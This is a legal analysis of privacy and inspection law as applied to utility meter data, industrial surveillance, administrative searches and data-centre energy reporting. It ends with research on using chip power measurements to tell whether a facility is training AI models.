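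It is uncertain whether the data are personal for the researcher, because a load curve can help identify a customer even without a name. Someone who knows that a neighbour was away for three weeks might find the only curve in the file that goes flat on those dates. Removing names protects people less when the file covers years of hourly readings than when it contains one monthly total. Even if the data were not personal for the researcher, the distributor would still have to tell customers about the possible recipients.

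The European Commission has proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data along similar lines. A definition based on what each holder of the data can reasonably find out would help researchers more than the Spanish grid operator, because the operator could still obtain addresses. A government agency that replaced names with codes but kept the power to demand the names would also have little reason to expect the law to stop covering the readings.

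### Switzerland: a water meter with a long memory

Switzerland is outside the EU, so the Spanish judgment and *EDPS v SRB* do not bind its courts, which start from the Swiss constitution. The constitution protects people against misuse of their personal data, and the courts interpret this protection as a right to decide whether and why others use information about them. The state can restrict that right only if the restriction has a legal basis, serves a public interest and is proportionate.

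In October 2017, the village of Auenstein installed a radio water meter in a man's home. He asked for a conventional one, but the council refused. It later said he could add a module that transmitted only on the reading date if he paid for it. The canton's data protection commissioner had advised the village to use mechanical meters, switch off the radios or choose more protective default settings. This advice was not binding, and the man lost in the cantonal courts.

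According to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *1C_273/2020* (2021), published as BGE 147 I 346, the meter stored its reading, the highest and lowest flow, and any alarm every hour. It kept these values for 252 days (6,048 hourly sets) before overwriting them. It also broadcast encrypted data by radio every 30 or 45 seconds. Once a year, someone drove through the village with a receiver and collected only the current reading from each meter, which was all the village needed for billing.

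The cantonal court had thought the risk of misuse was tiny. According to the manufacturer, an ordinary computer would need 640 quintillion years to break the encryption. The court reasoned that a burglar had much easier ways to find out whether someone was home, and that a village employee who wanted to profile residents would have to drive round every day. It added that a mechanical meter also records water use continuously.

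The Federal Supreme Court accepted that the data was very well protected, but ruled on 5 January 2021 that most of this processing was unlawful. It divided the data according to whether the village needed it for billing:

| What the meter or the village did | Needed for billing? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded and transmitted the reading on the billing date, and used it for the bill | Yes | Lawful |
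| Stored hourly values for 252 days | No | Unlawful |
| Broadcast data every 30 seconds all year | No | Unlawful |

The village's water rules allowed remote reading and set charges by the cubic metre. They did not cover storing hourly values or broadcasting all year, so neither practice had a legal basis. The court rejected the comparison with a mechanical meter, because a mechanical meter keeps overwriting its total, while this one let someone look back over eight months of hourly values. The village said it did not intend to do so, but the court held that this made no difference.

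The village had no intended use for the extra data, which weakened its case because data that served no purpose could not be necessary. Good security did not make up for this. In their best-known line, as translated by the legal website datenrecht.ch, the judges wrote that "non-existent data cannot be misused". They reasoned that if security were enough, an authority could collect whatever it liked as long as it encrypted the results.

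This approach, called data minimisation, is stricter than the reasoning in *Naperville*, where the city's promise to restrict police access counted in its favour. The Swiss judges first asked whether the village needed the data, so its safeguards could not justify recording data it had no use for. They also objected to storing hourly values that had never left the meter. France lets Linky meters store an hourly load curve unless the customer objects.

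The judgment is a little unclear about what the meter broadcast. According to its account of the facts, the village received only the current reading, but its reasoning sometimes suggests that the meter also broadcast the stored hourly values. This probably doesn't affect the result, because someone who could decode the current reading every 30 seconds would learn more about a household's routine than from the hourly values.

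### What the villager got, and what the ruling leaves open

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court annulled the cantonal judgment and sent the case back to the village council, but it did not grant the villager the mechanical meter he wanted. The council had to consider whether it could make the meter proportionate by adding the radio module, switching off the internal data store or finding some other solution. The village could keep remote reading and the efficiency it hoped to gain if it stopped producing the surplus data.

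An authority with a clear reason to collect detailed readings would have a stronger case than Auenstein. The judges distinguished the case from earlier ones about video surveillance and stored telecommunications records, in which officials kept data for possible criminal investigations. Lubishtani (2021), in *Compteurs d'eau intelligents et principes de l'évitement et de la minimisation*, similarly describes the unlawful storage and broadcasts as having no defined purpose. A village that wanted hourly readings to find leaks could state that purpose in its rules, but it would still have to show that it needed eight months of readings from every home.

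According to the Swiss Federal Office of Energy, a federal ordinance requires electricity smart meters to store 15-minute load-curve values for at least 60 days. That is 5,760 values, almost as many as the hourly records in Auenstein's water meter. Because the ordinance explicitly requires this storage, an electricity customer challenging it would have to argue that the ordinance lacks a sufficient legal foundation or requires more data than its purpose justifies. The water meter ruling doesn't answer either question.

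## Observing an industrial site from outside

The Spanish and Swiss courts protected readings that could reveal a person's daily habits. Readings from an industrial site mostly reveal what a company is doing, and in the leading American case on observing such a site from outside, the company lost.

In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1986), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to check whether power houses at Dow's 2,000-acre chemical plant in Midland, Michigan, were breaking federal air standards. Dow allowed one inspection in early 1978 but refused a second, at which EPA planned to take photographs. EPA considered applying for a warrant but instead hired a commercial photographer, who flew over the plant at 12,000, 3,000 and 1,200 feet and took about 75 pictures with a mapping camera that cost more than $22,000.

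Dow found out several weeks later and sued. The trial judge banned further flights, the Sixth Circuit reversed him, and the Supreme Court held five to four that the photography was not a search. All nine justices agreed that the Clean Air Act authorized EPA to take the pictures, because Congress does not have to list every method an agency may use to investigate.

### Why a factory yard is not a garden

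Courts protect the area immediately around a house, called the curtilage, because family life extends into it, but not the "open fields" further away. Dow argued that its plant had an "industrial curtilage" with the same protection as a garden.

Dow protected the site with a guarded eight-foot fence, closed-circuit television, motion detectors and a ban on unauthorised cameras, and had spent at least $3.25 million a year on security for a decade. But much of the equipment was outdoors, partly so that leaking gas would not build up around workers. Putting a roof over just one of the site's open-air plants would have cost about $15 million.

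Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority, accepted that the site fell between a curtilage and an open field. He thought it was more like a field when seen from the air, because the intimate activities of a home don't take place between the buildings of a chemical plant. He also noted that Dow had done nothing to block the view from above. Justice Lewis Powell pointed out in dissent that Dow's employees recorded the numbers of suspicious planes, traced the pilots and asked for their film. Burger replied that tracking down a photographer afterwards does not protect a site from photography.

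Dow might have lost even if it had won the argument about curtilage, because on the same day, in *Ciraolo*, the Court allowed naked-eye observation of a garden from the air. Dow therefore also needed to show that using a camera was legally different from looking. The trial judge had found that enlarged photographs could show pipes and power lines half an inch thick. Burger answered that the lines were visible only because they stood out against snow, and that nobody could make out a face or a secret document.

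Dow also argued that trade secret law would have barred its competitors from taking such pictures. Burger considered this irrelevant because EPA wanted to regulate Dow, not compete with it. If the government had used the photographs to compete, Dow might have had a claim under the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property. Federal law also limits what agencies can disclose about the trade secrets they learn.

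Powell thought the majority had let the method of surveillance decide whether Dow had any privacy. He warned that this would allow Fourth Amendment rights to suffer "gradual decay as technology advances". The Court later took this concern seriously in *Kyllo*, but only for homes.

### What the Court reserved

*Dow* permits aerial photography of outdoor areas. Burger wrote that the company "plainly" had a reasonable expectation of privacy inside its covered buildings, and that physical entry into an enclosed area would raise "significantly different questions".

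Burger also noted that the government had conceded it might need a warrant to use highly sophisticated devices not generally available to the public, "such as satellite technology". He added that a device that penetrated walls or windows to record confidential discussions of "chemical formulae or other trade secrets" would raise "far more serious questions".

The satellite example is out of date. In June 2025, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, cited new satellite images to show which gas turbines a company had added and removed at a data centre. A limit based on a technology's rarity weakens as the technology becomes common, and *Kyllo*'s criterion of general public use has the same problem. The listening device example is more useful to a business today because it depends on what the device can do and treats commercial secrets as worth protecting even though they aren't intimate.

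### How *Kyllo* distinguished *Dow*

In *Kyllo*, the government relied on Burger's remark in *Dow* that EPA's photographs had revealed no "intimate details", and argued that a thermal scan of a house didn't either. Scalia answered in the opinion that *Dow* had involved an industrial complex, and quoted Burger as saying it was important that the site was not right next to a private home.

*Kyllo* left *Dow* intact, including its suggestion that the sensitivity of the information matters at an industrial site. The two cases also differ because EPA photographed equipment that stood outdoors, while the agents in *Kyllo* measured heat on the outside of a house to learn about the inside. Neither ruling decides whether the government needs a warrant to use heat measurements to learn about the inside of a commercial building.

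### Thermal scans of barns and businesses

Before *Kyllo*, courts generally allowed police to scan any kind of building without a warrant. In 1995, for example, the Fifth Circuit ruled for the government after thermal readings of a steel building had helped agents get a warrant and find 770 marijuana plants.

In *U.S. v. Elkins* (2002), the Sixth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to consider a commercial building after *Kyllo*, but it avoided deciding whether *Kyllo* applied to such buildings. Memphis police had received an anonymous tip that James and Carol Elkins were growing marijuana. In August 1996, with help from the Tennessee National Guard, they scanned several of the couple's commercial buildings for heat, one of them from a helicopter. Two were unusually hot. At one of these, an officer bent down and saw marijuana leaves through a gap of less than an inch around a pipe.

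The trial court in *Elkins* treated the scans as an illegal search. On appeal, the Sixth Circuit wrote that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in business premises, though a weaker one than at home, and that no federal precedent since *Kyllo* dealt with thermal imaging of commercial property. It then declined to decide whether police may scan a business without a warrant, because courts should avoid unnecessary constitutional questions. In *False Security*, a law student's paper on thermal imaging of non-residential buildings, Desmond (2007) says the court could resolve the matter by looking at the couple's consent to a search. Consent can't be the whole explanation, because James Elkins withdrew his for one of the hot buildings, and the court's account of the facts mentions none from him for the other.

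Desmond found little agreement among other courts:

| Case | What police scanned | What the court said about the scan |
|---|---|---|
| *Johnson* (Ninth Circuit) | Barn | Lawful, because *Kyllo* "applies only to a home" |
| *Schumacher* (Idaho) | Barn | Unlawful search |
| *Mordowanec* (Connecticut) | Commercial property | Undecided; other evidence supported the warrant |
| *Keppeler* (California) | Barn | "Still an open question" |
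| *Kitzke* (Wyoming) | Non-residential buildings | Undecided, but noted that police had not scanned the home |
| *Johnston* (Alaska) | Home and commercial building | Called it an "illegal search" and sent the case back |

The two clearest rulings contradict each other, and both are fairly weak guides. The Ninth Circuit decided *Johnson* in a short, unpublished opinion. In the Idaho Court of Appeals' *State v. Schumacher* (2001), the state did not dispute that the owner had a reasonable expectation of privacy in his barn. It argued only that thermal imaging was not a search, an argument *Kyllo* had just rejected. The Idaho judges quoted *Kyllo*'s words about the "interior of the home" without explaining why they applied to an apparently unoccupied barn. The Alaska case is also a weak guide, because police there had scanned a home as well.

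Desmond argues that *Kyllo*'s protection should cover any building whose interior is private. His best evidence is *Karo*, the beeper case. Agents tracked a can of ether to commercial storage facilities, where the beeper could not show which locker it was in. The Supreme Court said the result would have been different if the beeper had identified the locker, because the suspects had a reasonable expectation of privacy in it. A storage locker is not a home, so this passage is hard to reconcile with the view that only homes have protection from sensing technology. However, Desmond concedes that the majority in *Kyllo* probably meant to protect only homes, because it wrote a broad rule about technology and could easily have written an equally broad one about buildings.

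### The Memphis turbines

In June 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI announced a large data centre in Memphis, later called Colossus 1, and soon began installing gas turbines to power it. According to *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, the county health department had no permits on file for the turbines that August. xAI applied for a permit for 15 of them in January 2025.

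On 9 April 2025, SELC and SouthWings, a nonprofit that organises flights for conservation groups, released aerial photographs showing 35 turbines. Memphis mayor Paul Young said he had been in touch with xAI and that only 15 were on. "The other ones are stored on the site," he said, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI accused of pollution over Memphis supercomputer*, a Guardian report reposted by e-mc2.gr.

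SELC and SouthWings then took thermal images, which showed 33 turbines giving off significant heat. Heat doesn't quite prove that a turbine is running, because turbines take time to cool after they shut down. But that can hardly explain why 18 extra turbines, which were supposed to be in storage, were hot.

In a webinar quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, a speaker named Lynn said xAI needed no air permits for the 35 turbines because temporary sources could stay for up to 364 days. The company's defence did not depend on how many turbines were running. County officials also said no permit was needed. In June, SELC gave notice on behalf of the NAACP that it would sue, and SELC says xAI then removed every unpermitted turbine. The county approved 15 turbines in July, and a local board dismissed SELC's appeal as moot in December.

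By then, xAI had parked another 27 turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre. In January 2026, EPA reiterated that such turbines need permits even if portable. Nearly two weeks later, journalists flew a thermal drone over the site and found 15 turbines running without permits. They also obtained public records showing that 18 had operated since at least November, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*. The company did not respond to their questions. The state regulator said that the turbines were mobile and therefore exempt under Mississippi's rules, and that EPA's statement had not changed this.

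Thermal images were good evidence of whether the turbines were running, which officials in Memphis had got wrong. The images did not help resolve whether the turbines needed permits. They also gave no information about what the computers were calculating, because they showed the turbines outdoors.

### Private observers and regulators

If EPA had taken the Memphis images itself, it would probably not have needed a warrant, because the turbines, like Dow's equipment, stood outdoors and were visible from the air. Thermal cameras are also much easier to buy now than when the Court decided *Kyllo*.

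The Fourth Amendment did not restrict SELC, because it binds only the government. Private observers must still obey other laws, such as those on trespass and aviation. Trade secret law can stop a competitor from photographing a plant to copy it, but Burger noted that it does not stop an airline passenger or a mapmaker from taking the same picture.

A regulator can generally use what a private observer discovers independently. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a parcel company opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents could look at what the employees had already found, but that courts must separately examine anything further the agents did. A regulator that receives a thermal image from a campaign group can therefore study it and rely on it when seeking an inspection or demanding records. The regulator would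 need its own justification to go further, for example by using a more powerful sensor to look inside the building.

The law treats a private firm's flight differently if the regulator asks for it. In *Dow*, a private firm took the photographs, but the courts treated the photography as EPA's own act because the agency had hired the firm.

Private observers can sometimes act without the regulator, because the Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters directly (Jones, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, 2026). The NAACP sued xAI over the Southaven turbines in April 2026, and in October Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. She wrote that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's air quality plan (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026), which contradicts the state regulator's position. She has not decided whether xAI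 broke the law.

### Sensing what happens inside a data centre

A government that wanted to know what a data centre's computers are doing, not just whether its generators are on, could measure the heat leaving the building or the weak electromagnetic signals that electrical equipment gives off. It is an open question whether this would be the kind of penetrating technique that the Court did not rule on in *Dow*.

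The government would argue that its sensors don't penetrate the walls and only pick up what has already come out. Scalia rejected that argument in *Kyllo*, but that case involved a home. *Katz* is more helpful to a company because it involved a public telephone booth. Burger's warning about trade secrets also helps, since a company may regard the design of its AI training runs as its most valuable secret.

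The two sides would also disagree about whether a court should consider what the sensor could reveal or only what it did reveal. Burger looked at the EPA's actual photographs and quoted an earlier statement that a potential invasion of privacy is not a search. Kagan rejected that approach in *Chatrie*, but her reasoning concerned people's movements, and a court could decline to extend it to a company's machines.

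Whether the government needs a warrant probably depends largely on what it measures. A thermal picture of cooling units on a roof is very similar to the pictures of the Memphis turbines, and it would probably be legal under *Dow* even if an analyst could use it to estimate how hard the computers were working. A receiver that recovered the data inside a processor would be much closer to Burger's listening device, and the government would probably need a warrant to use it. A sensor that revealed only whether the computers were training an AI model or answering users' questions would be the hardest case, because it would expose something about the interior that the company may want to keep secret, but much less than a recorded conversation would.

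## Compulsory inspections and energy reporting by businesses

If an agency can't learn enough from outside a building, it can ask to go in or order the company to hand over information. American courts have ruled on both powers in cases about plumbers, salt producers, scrapyards and motels, and have given businesses moderate protection against inspections but much less against written demands.

### *Barlow's*: a warrant without suspicion

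In September 1975, a federal safety inspector asked to see the work areas of an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Bill Barlow, who ran the firm, asked whether anyone had complained. No one had; the agency's selection process had picked the firm. The inspector had no warrant, so Barlow turned him away. The government then got a court order requiring Barlow to let the inspector in, but Barlow refused again and sued.

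The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 let inspectors enter workplaces and did not expressly require a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to three that warrantless inspections under the act violated the Fourth Amendment. Anger over British officials' use of sweeping search powers against colonial merchants had helped produce the amendment, so Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, found it untenable that it protected homes but not businesses.

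The government argued that inspectors needed to arrive unannounced because an employer could quickly hide some hazards. White answered that most businesses would agree to an inspection, and that an inspector who expected trouble could get a warrant without telling the owner. The Labor Department's regulations already directed officials to take legal action when an owner refused entry, so it was hard to argue that doing this would seriously hamper enforcement.

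White also made the warrant easy to get. An inspector can get one by showing that the agency chose the firm under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the number of employees in different industries and how often the agency wants to inspect each one. The inspector does not need evidence that the firm is breaking the law.

Justice Stevens dissented, arguing that the Fourth Amendment allows warrants only on probable cause, which a routine inspection lacks by definition. He would have asked only whether the inspection programme was reasonable. The text supported him, but White's weaker warrant still prevents inspectors from choosing targets on a whim and lets the owner see what they may examine. In Barlow's case, the government had told the trial court that the inspection was part of a programme, without describing the programme or explaining why it included his firm.

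The U.S. Supreme Court also rejected the government's claim that inspectors could go through a wide range of company documents without a warrant. This ruling would matter more in a data centre than in a plumbing firm, because inspectors would learn much less from looking at rows of identical servers than from reading the logs of what the servers ran.

If Congress gave an agency the power to inspect data centres, the agency could probably satisfy *Barlow's* by visiting every site above 100 megawatts once a year, without having to suspect any operator of wrongdoing. It could also use information from employees, since Justice White wrote that they remain free to report what they see at work.

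### *Morton Salt*: satisfying "official curiosity"

Agencies have even more freedom when they ask for information in writing. After a court enforced a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order against unfair competition by several salt producers, the FTC told them to file reports showing how they were complying. Two companies refused, arguing that the FTC had no power to require the reports and that the demand violated the Fourth Amendment.

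In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against companies that had challenged a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demand for compliance reports. The Court held that an agency's demand for information is lawful if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand "is not too indefinite", and the information is reasonably relevant. The FTC could check that companies were obeying the law even if it acted out of "nothing more than official curiosity". The Ninth Circuit applied a similarly low standard of relevance in *Golden Valley*, when federal drug agents sought a utility's records.

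The Court wrote in the opinion that corporations "can claim no equality with individuals" on privacy, because they get their legal existence and other privileges from the public. It later took a similar view of the federal freedom of information law. As Pollman explains, the Court held in *FCC v. AT&T* (2011) that a corporation can't use that law's exemption for "personal privacy" to keep documents secret. A company that wants an agency to withhold its energy data has to rely on other protections, such as those for trade secrets.

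Under *Morton Salt*, however, an investigation can be so sweeping, and so unrelated to its supposed subject, that it exceeds the agency's power. One of the companies feared that the FTC might require carmakers to file actual cars with their reports, and the Court said the FTC would have to stop well short of that. A demand for a data centre's annual electricity use is far from this limit. A demand that an AI developer file a complete copy of its model would be much closer, because the agency would receive the product itself instead of a report about it.

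The agency also needs statutory authority. The U.S. Supreme Court first examined at length whether Congress had authorised the FTC to require these reports, then turned to the Constitution. The companies pointed out that the FTC had never used its power in this way. The Court replied that an agency does not lose a power by not using it, so an old statute with broad wording can support a new kind of demand.

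### *Patel*: a chance to object first

Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle and method of payment, keep the records for 90 days, and show them to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused could go to jail for six months. A group of motel operators sued and won by five votes to four in the U.S. Supreme Court case *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015).

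Justice Sonia Sotomayor's majority opinion assumed, for the sake of argument, that checking the registers was an administrative search and not a criminal investigation. It held that the city still had to offer precompliance review, a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a government demand before facing a penalty for refusing it. Under the city's rule, police could arrest an operator on the spot for refusing. Sotomayor wrote that even if police had searched a hotel ten times a day for three months without finding a violation, its operator would still risk arrest by refusing the next search.

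The remedy is fairly light, because an officer can issue an administrative subpoena, typically a simple form, without probable cause. If the hotel objects, it can ask an administrative judge to cancel the subpoena. Sotomayor expected objections to be rare. If the officer reasonably suspects that someone will alter the register before the hearing, he can guard it until then. A regulator worried that someone will alter computer logs might seek an order to preserve them. Officials can still get a warrant without notice and make a surprise inspection.

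Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought this was unnecessary. He wrote that a quick look at a guest register was an "eminently reasonable" way to check that motels were filling it in, particularly since human traffickers use motels. Sotomayor answered that trafficking cases like those he described were emergencies, in which police can already act without a warrant.

In *Morton Salt* (1950), the salt companies worried that an agency could let ruinous fines build up before any judge reviewed its demand, and the Court did not decide what a company could do about that. After *Patel*, a company should be able to challenge a demand before fines build up. But the judge will normally apply *Morton Salt*'s loose test, so the company is more likely to win a delay or a narrower demand than to defeat the demand entirely.

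A data centre operator's electricity supplier also has records of the operator's consumption, so a regulator could subpoena the supplier instead. It would then be up to the supplier to object, and it may not care enough to do so. The motel operators in *Patel* were defending their own registers, but under *Miller* a data centre operator would struggle to claim Fourth Amendment protection for another company's business records. A court might well refuse to extend *Chatrie* to a corporation's power use.

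### *Burger*: when inspectors need no warrant

Inspectors do not need a warrant to inspect businesses in some "closely regulated" industries. On 17 November 1982, five plainclothes police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of the vehicles he had bought. He had neither. They copied identification numbers from cars and parts in the yard, learned from a police computer that some were stolen, and arrested him.

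A New York statute allowed such inspections without a warrant. The state's highest court struck it down as a way of looking for evidence of crime, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that someone who goes into a closely regulated business expects less privacy. A warrantless inspection of such a business is lawful if it meets three conditions:

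- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspecting without a warrant is necessary to make the regulation work.
- The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant, which means that it tells owners to expect inspections and limits when, where and what officials can inspect.

New York met all three requirements. Thieves stole more than 130,000 cars in the state in 1976, and junkyards were a major market for the parts. Stolen parts pass through a yard quickly, so inspectors had to arrive unannounced. The statute gave owners notice that officials would inspect regularly, and it limited inspections to business hours and to records, vehicles and parts on the premises.

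Blackmun saw no constitutional problem with the inspectors being police officers or finding evidence of a crime. *Burger* could therefore be a powerful tool for a government, but states can reject its exception under their own constitutions, as New York's highest court did in 1992.

Los Angeles tried to use *Burger* in *Patel*. Sotomayor replied that in 45 years the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries:

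| Industry | Case | What set the industry apart |
|---|---|---|
| Liquor | *Colonnade* (1970) | A long history of close supervision |
| Firearms | *Biswell* (1972) | Federal licences and the link to violent crime |
| Mining | *Dewey* (1981) | Among the most hazardous industries in the country |
| Vehicle junkyards | *Burger* (1987) | A major market for stolen cars and parts |

Hotels did not belong on this list, she wrote, because nothing inherent in running one "poses a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Hotels needed licences, paid taxes and had to meet sanitary standards, but if such ordinary rules were enough, almost any business would qualify. In *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, an analysis for the legal website SCOTUSblog, Little (2015) thought the Court appeared to be restricting the exception generally.

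### Could data centres or AI developers qualify?

Data centres almost certainly don't qualify as a closely regulated industry now. Their owners must follow building codes and get air permits for some generators, but so must many other businesses. No federal law requires a licence to run a data centre. Most of what happens in one is harmless. An operator who rents out servers is much like a hotel owner, since some customers may use the premises for something dangerous without making the business itself dangerous. Sotomayor made almost the same argument about hotels.

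Developers of the most capable AI models are better candidates, because a government could argue that the model itself is hazardous. But they are still not regulated as comprehensively as the Court has required. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not establish regular inspections of their premises, so developers would not know from it that inspectors will come. Congress was considering stronger rules in late 2026 but had not passed them.

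Being new would not exempt the AI industry from warrantless inspections forever. In *Donovan v. Dewey*, the case about mines, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to make the length of time an industry had been regulated decisive. It reasoned that otherwise a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never be subject to warrantless inspections, however carefully Congress designed them. New York's inspection rule was only three years old when police visited Burger. But Blackmun also relied on New York having regulated ordinary junk shops for at least 140 years, and AI has no obvious predecessor with such a history.

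Congress would therefore have to do more than authorize warrantless inspections of AI developers. In *Patel*, even the city did not argue that its inspection rule could by itself make hotels closely regulated. A licensing system with detailed safety standards, record-keeping duties and scheduled inspections would have a much better chance of being upheld, especially if Congress could point to evidence of serious danger.

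The government would still have to show that it needed warrantless inspections. It could argue that an operator can stop or replace a computing job within minutes, just as a junkyard can sell a stolen part. The operator would answer that an inspector can get a warrant without telling the operator, and that the Court considered this adequate in *Barlow's*. The government's argument seems stronger for anything an inspector can see only while a job is running, and the operator's for data that stays in logs.

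The dispute may matter less than it appears. An agency can get an inspection warrant by showing that it followed a neutral plan, so relying on *Burger* mostly spares it some paperwork and a short delay. Designing a good inspection programme is more important, because the agency needs one whether it gets a warrant or relies on *Burger*.

### The cryptocurrency miners' survey

In early 2024, the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) tried to make cryptocurrency miners report their electricity use, but gave up within about five weeks. This was the most relevant test of compulsory energy reporting in the United States, though it had little to do with the Fourth Amendment.

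Mining companies fill large buildings with specialised computers that compete to earn new bitcoin. EIA estimated that they used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity, a wide range that suggests nobody knew the true figure. Its new survey, Form EIA-862, was supposed to run monthly for six months. It asked companies where their facilities were, how much electricity they used, who supplied it, how many mining machines they had and how fast those machines computed. Companies were required to answer and could face penalties if they refused.

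Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that wants to ask ten or more people or companies the same questions must normally publish its plan, accept public comments for 60 days, and then get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. OMB can approve a survey without this process in certain emergencies, such as when the delay is reasonably likely to cause public harm, but that approval lasts at most 180 days.

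EIA asked for emergency approval in January 2024. It said the price of bitcoin had risen by about 50% in three months, which would encourage more mining, and that a cold snap was already straining the electricity system. Together, these could raise consumers' prices, as mining had done in Plattsburgh, New York, in 2018. OMB approved the survey on 26 January.

The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, and Riot Platforms, a large mining company, sued in federal court in Waco, Texas, on 22 February. They argued that there was no emergency and that EIA had skipped the public comments the law required. Judge Alan Albright issued a temporary restraining order the next day. He thought the companies would probably show that EIA's reasons fell far short of an emergency. His order stopped EIA from requiring answers or sharing the ones it already had.

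On 1 March, the two sides agreed that EIA would end the emergency survey and destroy the information it had received. If EIA wanted to continue, it would publish a new notice and accept comments for 60 days.

Albright's scepticism was justified. Bitcoin's price often moves sharply, and officials had known about Plattsburgh for six years. A monthly survey was also a poor response to a cold snap, because the weather would probably have changed before EIA could analyse the answers.

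However, the case does not show that miners have a right to keep their electricity use private. The companies objected to handing over confidential business information, and Albright counted this among the harms they would suffer if they had to answer before he decided the case. But their legal claim was about procedure, and he did not decide whether EIA could ask these questions after proper notice. It probably could under *Morton Salt*, because Congress had given it broad power to collect energy data, and the questions were specific and plainly relevant to electricity demand.

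### What data centres report in the EU

Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, which the European Commission adopted in March 2024 under the EU's energy efficiency directive, requires operators to report on any data centre whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Data centres used only for defence or civil protection are exempt. The first reports were due in September 2024 and the second in May 2025. After that, operators must report every May on the previous calendar year.

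Operators report the total energy their site used and how much of it went to computing equipment. They also report water use, the temperature and reuse of waste heat, renewable energy, server and storage capacity, and the amount of data going in and out. The Commission uses some of these figures to calculate efficiency measures, such as the ratio of a site's total energy use to that of its computing equipment.

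The regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep figures about individual data centres confidential, because those figures affect the owners' commercial interests. The public sees only combined figures for each country and for the EU. Unlike the GDPR, which protects individuals, this rule protects businesses.

An official who could see the individual reports could estimate how busy each site was. A data centre with 100 megawatts of computing equipment could use at most 876 gigawatt-hours in a year on that equipment, so a reported 700 gigawatt-hours would mean that it ran at about 80% of its maximum on average. The official still couldn't tell whether the computers spent the year training AI models or answering users' questions. The server capacity figure wouldn't show this either, because it describes only the equipment installed. The traffic figures might identify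 a site that streams video, but they would be weak evidence about AI, since chatbots mostly send text.

### US reporting in late 2026

EIA returned to the subject more carefully in March 2026, when it announced voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies operating data centres in these areas and planned to ask each about at least one site.

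In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had asked for an annual mandatory survey, EIA (2026) said it planned to create one after testing its questions. The pilot surveys asked about annual electricity consumption, on-site power generation, cooling, servers, and building size and age. EIA planned to test a revised questionnaire in at least three more states by the end of September. It repeatedly cited the Paperwork Reduction Act in the letter and promised to follow the law's procedures for notice and public comment, which suggests that it had learned from the miners' lawsuit.

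The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) presented the letter as a victory. The title was premature because EIA had announced a plan, but no company had to report anything yet.

EIA formally proposed the survey on 27 November. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the new Form EIA-872 would go to every US data centre designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment. EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking nearly nine hours, at a total cost of about $1.2 million. It plans to run the survey in 2027 and ask about 2026. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and OMB must then approve the form.

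The notice does not list the questions or say whether data centres would have to answer. The April letter suggests that they would, but this is worth clearing up, because a voluntary survey might miss the operators with most to hide. The three schemes differ quite a lot:

| | EIA's miners' survey | EU data centre reporting | EIA's proposed survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Cryptocurrency miners that EIA selected | Data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment | Data centres designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment |
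| How often | Monthly for six months | Yearly | Yearly |
| Compulsory | Yes | Yes | The notice does not say |
| Status in December 2026 | Abandoned in 2024 | In force | Open for comment |

Other American rules focus on very large users. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on US data centre regulation, says the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal under which utilities must enter customers using 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads. The organisation that sets reliability standards for the North American grid has also proposed standards for computing sites of that size connected at more than 100 kilovolts. These rules are meant to protect the grid from overload, and they put part of the reporting duty on utilities, which already measure their customers' power use.

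EIA's survey would be of little direct use to an agency investigating a particular data centre. Voltgrid News reports that EIA would publish only combined figures under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. That law generally prohibits officials from using a company's answers for anything except statistics without its consent. EIA could therefore tell a regulator how much electricity American data centres use, but not which ones to inspect.

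## What the rulings imply for inferring a data centre's workload

EIA's proposed survey would count the electricity that data centres use. Some researchers want to use power data for the harder task of finding out whether a data centre is secretly training a large AI model. No court appears to have ruled on this kind of workload inference, so any legal answer has to draw on cases about homes, chemical plants, motels and phone records.

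### Proposals to check AI training through power use

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) says that many plans for regulating AI through its computers assume that someone can tell training from other work. There is fairly good evidence that this is possible with measurements taken close to the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of one Nvidia H200 chip 10 million times a second. From five-second recordings, they could tell training from non-AI work and from inference (running a finished model to answer users' questions) with 97% accuracy, on models that were new to their method.

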